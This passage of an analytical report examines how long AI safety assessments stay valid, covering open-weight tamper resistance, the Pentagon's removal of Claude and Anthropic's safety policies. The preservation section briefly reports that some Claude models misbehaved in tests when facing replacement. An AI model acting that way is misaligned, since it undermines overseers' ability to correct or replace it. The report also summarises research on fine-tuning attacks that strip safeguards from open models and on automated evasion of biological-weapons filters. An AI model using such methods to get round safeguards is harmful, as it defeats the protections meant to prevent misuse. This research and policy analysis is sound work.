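These estimates come from different tests, so they do not show a clear trend. AISI did find a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will match them. AISI also warns against applying the figures to other fields, so they provide little evidence of how much time remains to prepare for biological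 threats.

The gap measures how soon open models catch up with closed ones, not how long an open model takes to become obsolete. OpenAI's gpt-oss already had open rivals on the day it came out.

A few months may be long enough for a software company to write a fix but too short for the fix to reach its customers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos's point about speed, since the attacks worked on users who were still waiting for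 a fix that Firefox's developers had already written. The risk from an old model therefore fades only as fast as the slowest important defenders fix their systems.

### Safeguards that have to be in the weights

Users who have a model's weights can delete any separate filter, so lasting protection has to be part of the model itself. Developers' two main options are to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data and to train the model to resist later changes.

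OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that whether filtering works depends on how developers do it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data more thoroughly and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. (The lead author is not the O'Brien who worked on deployment corrections in 2023.) Their strictest filter used a list of terms connected with biological threats and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than an unfiltered one but did equally well on unrelated subjects.

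The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training did. They also didn't regain the knowledge when trained on harmless, unrelated text, which quickly undid the other protections. This is an advantage because many owners weaken safeguards by accident.

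The protection is much weaker against a deliberate attack than the number of steps suggests. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which O'Brien and colleagues say is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms. They expected attackers to have more trouble finding good training data, because the dataset the researchers used and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle would largely disappear if someone shared a suitable dataset.

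Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it, for instance through a search tool. "Circuit breaking", which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences the researchers tried could withstand an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Later studies have given a mixed picture:

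- **Larger models:** *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This worked better as models grew, and resisted retraining ten times as well as a leading method of removing knowledge afterwards.
- **Cost of an attack:** Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered virus data out of models that predict protein sequences. Undoing this cost more for larger models, but still only about $80 for the largest, which had three billion parameters. They estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filtering would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the data.
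- **Reliability of the measurements:** Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rescaled some of the *Deep Ignorance* weights in a way that left the model's answers unchanged but made it learn faster.

In Rosati and colleagues' experiment, the rescaled model reached 69% accuracy on its training questions after brief retraining, the same as the unfiltered model. Without rescaling, it reached 59%. The rescaled model still scored lower than the unfiltered model on new questions (54% versus 60%), but with only three runs of each, this difference could be chance. The experiment shows that a model can look durable partly because of the form in which the attacker receives its weights, though it does not prove that filtering is useless.

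Other researchers have found similar problems with durability claims. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, because earlier studies used different attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. *DETER* (2026), which proposes a new way to make models harder to retrain, cites evidence that stronger attacks can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier work.

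On this evidence, a skilled attacker with suitable data can remove the best-tested protections in about a day. Protection may last longer in much larger models because they take more resources to attack, but the filtering experiments described here used models far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Filtering is still worth doing because it stops accidents and people with less skill or data, but a developer cannot rely on it for as long as people may use the weights.

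### Outside audits and staged release

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates full-access audits as one of the two most important techniques, along with filtering training data. Auditors with full access can fine-tune a model as an attacker would, instead of only sending it questions.

In the outside review of gpt-oss, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang commented on OpenAI's method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them and made several useful changes, including better tests of whether the model could correct laboratory procedures. METR says OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether the release was wise. The early results METR saw came from a different model, o4-mini.

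OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology, but did not share them. METR could therefore comment on how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not on whether the thresholds were right. Publishing the thresholds would have a lasting benefit for an open model, because outsiders could test the model against them again in 2028 with the tools available then.

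Staged release gives a developer some months of observed use and can also reduce marginal risk. If open models trail leading ones by four to seven months, a developer that hosted a leading model for about that long would publish the weights when other open models were close to catching up. But the developer would learn little about malicious fine-tuning from the hosted stage, because users could not freely alter the weights, so it would still have to run a test like OpenAI's.

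Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users with approved purposes. This would preserve some of the benefits of openness, though one leak would end the developer's control. AISI suggests that after a full release, a developer can still stop offering the download and publish a safer replacement.

### What openness gives in return

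People who build on open weights can inspect the model, adapt it to their own work and keep their data private. AI Frontiers argues that if developers always keep open models behind the best closed ones, everyone else will have to rent important technology from a few companies. AISI is more worried about misuse, but it also sees a benefit in providers being unable to change or withdraw an open model that people rely on. The scientists whose work depended on hosted models that have since shut down could still rerun their experiments if they had used open ones.

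Open release also helps safety research. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the *Deep Ignorance* results because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look acceptable, so that outsiders could study whether reading a model's reasoning helps to detect misbehaviour.

AI Frontiers goes further and argues that governments should restrict open models only on strong evidence of harm, since banks, security companies and DNA suppliers can also block misuse. In August 2025 it argued that even the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage. The advances of 2026 make that claim hard to defend for hacking, but the point that other institutions can help block misuse still holds.

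OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss, so a laboratory or an attacker can plan to use it for ten years. OpenAI's decision to accept this was defensible because the model stayed below the High threshold after a serious attempt to make it dangerous. If the model had reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that last as long as the copies, and researchers have not yet shown that they can build them.

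## Claude in US military systems: how long an embedded model takes to remove

Anthropic has never published the weights of Claude, its family of language models, so a customer that wants to stop using Claude does not have to worry about copies held by others. In February 2026, the US government ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Some agencies cut off access the same day, but the military was still using it seven months later.

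The order came out of a contract dispute, not a fault in the model, so it is an imperfect test of how long correction takes. But the resulting court case produced an unusually detailed public record of how an organisation removes a model built into its work.

### Where the Pentagon used Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) identifies the data-analysis company Palantir as the partner that brought Claude into classified work. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with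 the Pentagon's AI office.

Claude's best-known military integration was in Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and rank targets in Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described a more modest role in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* She said Claude sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Pentagon staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software.

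### Six months on paper, seven in practice

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on it. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered his staff to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, a deadline that would have fallen on 1 September.

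Early estimates suggested this was optimistic. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Parameter reported that Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, thought recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

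Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September. He said that Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). However, sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both accounts could be true if those operations used Claude outside Maven. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a reprint of a BBC report, said on 5 October, just over seven months after Trump's order, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

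Whether the Pentagon missed its deadline is less clear. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes that deadline as earlier than the Pentagon's, so the department may have extended the original 180 days. The California court had also suspended the orders on 26 March, though it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a second designation under another law stayed in force. In April, news reports cited by the court said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos.

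The seven months therefore include some political and legal delays as well as technical work. Even so, Saunders's estimate was too high for most systems. The Pentagon may have hurried its approvals, or Saunders may have been thinking of the hardest cases. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI had also agreed to supply models for classified networks, so the Pentagon had a possible replacement early on.

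### Why replacement is slow

Most of the delay in replacing a model comes from what has to happen before and after the new one is installed. Scientific American reported that the installation itself takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models".

The new model needs permission to run on a classified network, and the security reviews are slow even for familiar products. Kahn said installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The company may need vetting too, and Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version of Claude before approving it, so even a customer that stays with the same developer must wait for a corrected model.

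Maven used many prompts and workflows that its builders had created with Claude, according to The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). These may not work with another model. Developers usually adjust the wording of a prompt, which is a set of written instructions, until the model gives useful answers in a form that the next program can read. A different model may interpret the same words differently or format its answer differently. Someone then has to rewrite the prompt and test it on realistic cases, and repeat this for each workflow.

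Before removing a model, an organisation has to find out where it uses it. The Pentagon's removal order also covered its contractors, whose products might contain Claude or code that Claude had written. Trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on what to do about such products, and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

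Staff also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Experienced users of Claude knew which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, worried that it would rise slightly during the change. People would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The most skilled users would be most at risk, since they had built the most elaborate workflows. Replacing a model can therefore introduce new errors, especially if an organisation does it in a hurry.

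The civilian agencies had far less of this work to do. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Their staff probably used Claude mainly as a separate tool, so the agencies could remove it without breaking other systems. The same order took anywhere from hours to seven months to carry out, depending on how much each agency had built around the models.

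### Removal without a replacement

The Pentagon could presumably have removed Claude much faster if it had been willing to do without it. A dangerous fault might have justified that, but the military was fighting in Iran and did not want to lose a tool it was using there. Even the partial withdrawal in March disrupted work. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that staff were doing some of Claude's data searches by hand in Microsoft Excel, and that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code.

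An organisation that depends on a model will often keep it until the replacement works, unless the fault is clearly worse than the interruption. In such cases, safety planners should assume that correcting a fault will take as long as replacing the model. If the Pentagon reviewed its models every three months and needed seven to replace one, each assessment would have to remain valid for ten months. If replacement took 18 months, Saunders's upper estimate, it would have to remain valid for 21.

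A customer can shorten the removal time by keeping a second model ready. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that defence leaders had only recently realised how indispensable Anthropic was. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended fallback systems, among other preparations, in 2023, but these systems take continuing work. A second model helps in an emergency only if it is already approved, someone has tested the important prompts on it, and staff have practised using it.

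Officials and contractors now describe the change as a success. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to play down the difficulty, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. But if they are right, a large organisation can replace an embedded model within months, even during a war, when its leaders insist on it.

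### Who can change a model once a customer has it

Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than OpenAI has over ChatGPT. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on use. To change how Claude Gov behaved, it had to train a new model and offer it to the Pentagon.

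Anthropic therefore lost control of each model roughly when it delivered it, although the weights were never public. The Pentagon and its contractors could still switch the model off, whereas nobody can withdraw an openly released model. But they could not repair it themselves, and Anthropic would learn of most faults only if they reported them. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, while the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful use and sometimes intervene.

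The government at first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. In a 2 March memo, Michael warned that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour. By 24 March he had dropped this claim and described only the risk in updates. The government's lawyers later said the danger was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the government's case on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that open disagreement over a contract did not make a company a supply-chain risk under the relevant law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She wrote that many defence suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that the government had shown no good reason to suspect Anthropic in particular.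 Anthropic said it had set its two limits because Claude was not reliable enough for those uses, and it had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit reached the opposite result on the second designation. In April, when it refused to suspend the designation, it asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and held that weighing such risks was Hegseth's job. The two rulings concern different laws, so one does not automatically cancel the other. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full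 court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for safety planning. Planning just a few months ahead is safe only if the provider can change or withdraw a model when a review finds something wrong, as OpenAI did with the faulty version of GPT-4o. An army might see that power as a threat, because a supplier could also use it to sabotage a model overnight.

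The army's position would be reasonable even if it trusted the supplier's motives. The faulty version of GPT-4o was itself an update, and developers using a fixed snapshot never received it. Safeguards can also interfere with a customer's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official complained that Claude might unexpectedly block some uses.

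The customer can control the off switch and still receive corrections from the developer. A contract could require the developer to report faults and supply repaired versions. It could also require the customer to report failures, and to test and install each repair within a fixed time. This would be slower than letting the developer change the model directly, and the planning horizon would have to include time for the customer's testing. It would also work badly if the two no longer trusted each other, since the customer might suspect the repair.

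### When the model is part of the chip

Hardware can tie a customer to one model even more closely. Ordinary AI chips load a model's weights from memory, so an operator can change models by loading another file. In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced a chip whose circuitry permanently encodes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in July 2024. This makes the model run very fast, but the chip's owner can change the weights only by replacing the chip.

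Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months, and that customers can adjust the model on an existing chip with adapters. An adapter might correct some faults in behaviour, though the original weights would remain. Correcting a more serious fault would require time to design and make a new chip, deliver it and install it in every machine. A data centre could switch off the old chips while it waited, but if a manufacturer put such chips in cars or medical devices, the old model could stay in use for as long as people kept the products.

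## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: how far ahead a developer plans

A customer can keep a model for years, and in that time the developer may rewrite its own safety rules more than once. Anthropic sets out its rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks such as AI help with biological weapons. The policy was the first of its kind when it was published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Some US states now require such frameworks. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It is the ninth edition in less than three years and the fifth since February.

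### An early warning that proved hard to build

The first version of the policy required Anthropic to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic also had to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Suppose a model passes its tests at an effective compute of E. The dangerous level then lies beyond 6E, and Anthropic would test again at 4E, before any successor could become dangerous. The gap between 4E and 6E would leave some time to prepare safeguards. This is the same reasoning as R + T, measured in growth in effective compute instead of months.

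In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further research would change the results. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Each change was reasonable, but together they lengthened the interval and removed the fixed margin meant to cover it.

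### What a risk report covers

Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, however old, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports.

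Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, dates the second to 14 August. If the third appears six months later, people will by then have relied on a description of July's models for seven months. Retiring a model with the usual 60 days' notice takes about two more months, so each assessment has to hold for about nine months. Anthropic can act faster when it only has to tighten a filter.

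The policy also requires analyses between reports, but only when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. If an older model becomes more dangerous because someone has found a better way to use it, the policy doesn't require an analysis until the next report.

Even a scheduled review may miss a fault. According to the same commentary, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap lasted almost twice as long as the longest permitted interval between reports. Anthropic then revised upward its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

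### Safety goals with dates

Anthropic sets out its plans for future safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets it will grade itself against rather than hard commitments. The table shows what has happened to some of these goals, based on the roadmap and *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions.

| Goal | First target date | Position in October 2026 |
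|---|---|---|
| Review how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished in March; no further goal set |
| Plan a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Check training against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find ways around safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved in October |
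| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic's record on its dated goals is fairly good. For the testing goal, it compared an automated system with people paid to get past its biological-weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, while the people took weeks or months. Dated goals also let outsiders see where Anthropic did less than it had planned. It stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed, and it acknowledged that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned. When it retired the alignment goal, no dated goal for alignment remained on the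 list.

The roadmap's plans do not reach far ahead, however. On 19 October 2026, its most distant target was less than nine months away. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks later and says it will not retire the model before 9 November 2027. The October roadmap has no dated goals for the last four months before that date.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise.

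Anthropic split its policy in two. One part lists what the company expects to do regardless of what others do. The other makes recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the rest.

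Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

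Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 made explicit that it remains free to do so. Outsiders cannot plan on such a pause, because Anthropic would decide at the time.

Critics answer that people had relied on the old promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, says that many had made important decisions because of it, and that the new document's basic principle is flexibility. GovAI was more sympathetic. It thought being honest about constraints was better than making a commitment the company would not keep, and said the value of the change would depend on how Anthropic used it and how other companies reacted.

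GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worse than none. But competition between AI companies was no surprise in 2026, and a promise to pause regardless of competitors is valuable mainly because companies compete. Anthropic withdrew its promise before facing the situation in which it would have been hardest to keep. It wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others continued, had "not yet arisen".

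### Twenty-nine months

The commitment lasted a little over 29 months, from 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026. That is longer than any Claude model has yet been generally available on Anthropic's API, and about as long as the first GPT-4o snapshot was available on OpenAI's. By that measure, the commitment seems to have lasted long enough.

But a model can outlast the policy it was released under. Anthropic's retirement list shows that nine Claude models were available on the day the promise ended, all of them released while it was in force. Four were still available in early December 2026. One of the four, Claude Opus 4.6, was released on 5 February 2026, 19 days before the change, and will remain available until at least February 2027. Anyone who chose it partly because of the old policy used it under that policy for less than three weeks.

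The change mattered less for those models than for later ones, since the promise was mainly about what Anthropic would build and release next. Still, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but can publish a new safety policy on the day it takes effect. Its board has to approve the new policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, but neither step gives customers any warning. Anthropic could apply a notice period to its safety commitments too, or keep the old terms for models it has already released.

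### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a four-year plan

Other developers also began by tying tests to growth in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI relied more on events, such as the launch of a new model or a significant change in how it offers an existing one. These triggers work well when the developer makes the changes, but less well when a model stays the same and the tools around it improve.

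The three companies' texts contain little about models already released. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version provides for updating a model's safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to offer, after release. Anthropic's 2024 version went further, requiring the company to withdraw a released model and offer a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger protection and Anthropic could not provide even a stopgap. Version 3.4 has no such rule. Anthropic must still assess its released models in every report, but it no longer specifies what finding would lead it to withdraw one.

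OpenAI's superalignment plan is a second test of how long a developer's commitments last. In July 2023 the company set up a team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

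The plan was meant to run for 48 months but lasted just over ten. OpenAI released GPT-4o the same week the plan ended, and the model's first snapshot stayed on the API almost three times as long as the team had existed. OpenAI continued some alignment research, and four years was a target for results rather than a promise about any particular model. But the plan depended on particular people and a share of a scarce resource, and neither was secure for even one year.

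### Why a developer might plan only months ahead

Anthropic has a good argument for planning in detail only a short way ahead. It says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. In earlier versions of the policy, the company tried to list required controls for future models, but it found the lists too rigid. It has had to revise its threshold for automated AI research twice since February, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

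The abilities of new models have also outrun expectations. METR measures them by "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Anthropic normally keeps a new model available for at least 12 months, and over that period the growth comes to

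2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10.

If the best models can manage ten-hour tasks when a company adopts a new Claude, the best models a year later would manage hundred-hour tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an AI forum, METR had earlier estimated that task length doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold in a year. A planner who trusted that estimate could have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of three within one model's guaranteed life.

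The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put yearly growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

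A larger doubt is whether the benchmark's tasks resemble ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR's harder-to-score tests support this doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Tenfold growth is therefore a fair estimate for well-defined tasks such as coding, but probably too high for work that needs judgement.

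The trend also describes growth in the newest models, whereas a Claude model released a year ago has the same weights as on its first day. Its own abilities may be easier to forecast than the trend suggests, and its marginal risk may fall as better models appear. But the assessment of its safeguards goes out of date quickly, because a filter that withstood the attackers of 2026 may face attackers in 2027 who can use a much more capable model to look for a way through.

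### A forecast that was late on arrival

Anthropic's August report shows how quickly even a six-month assessment can become outdated. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. A doubling matters because the policy treats it as a sign that AI progress may be starting to reinforce itself. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

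In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But it said the report understated the acceleration of AI R&D, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined more recent evidence and, according to AP (2026), concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible readings.

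The review appeared on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report and almost four months after the date the report described. Anthropic had released five more Claude models since August. METR had also found fault with the first report, concluding in May that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)). An outside check that lasts three months takes up half of a six-month review cycle. For the reviews it must commission, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, which would be considerably faster.

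On 19 October, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its safety goals by then. On 10 November, it said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for such acceleration. It based this on what it expected from future models, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But the filing came before the 1 January target for two goals still on the October list, automatic investigation of attacks and full records of Anthropic's own development work.

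This is strong evidence against making detailed forecasts several years ahead, but weaker evidence against making long commitments. Anthropic could promise to reassess every model it still offers in 2029, or say who would have the authority to withdraw one, without knowing what models will be able to do that year.

### Keeping the weights indefinitely

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when facing replacement, and Anthropic hoped that preservation would make this less likely. It also thought that models might conceivably have interests of their own.

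Keeping a model's weights does not keep the model in service. Most retired models are only stored, but paying subscribers can still use Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired from general use in January 2026, and developers can apply for access. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not offer to keep every model available, because the cost rises with each model it runs.

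Storing a retired model's weights has a clear safety benefit. If someone discovers in 2028 that a model retired in 2026 gave dangerous medical advice, Anthropic can run it again and find out how. But someone could steal the stored weights. *On model weight preservation*, an essay written soon after the announcement, imagines a model that turns out, months after release, to be extremely capable at designing biological weapons. The essay argues that Anthropic might then have to destroy the weights, and should not have promised to keep them.

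The published promise has no exception for such a case. A reader of the essay suggested keeping the dangerous model offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study it until a scheduled deletion date. That seems better than storing the model permanently or destroying it immediately, provided the company decides in advance who may set the date. Anthropic has to protect each stored model for as long as it keeps it, but its current security goals run only to July 2027.

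### If the developer fails or is sold

"The lifetime of Anthropic as a company" is also less definite than it sounds. A company can go bankrupt, sell its models, or merge into another and cease to exist while its computers keep running. Anthropic does not say what would happen to the weights in any of these cases. Its recent stock market flotation, which Newsroom America mentions, leaves the company and the promise in place but brings in shareholders who may question spending on something that earns no money.

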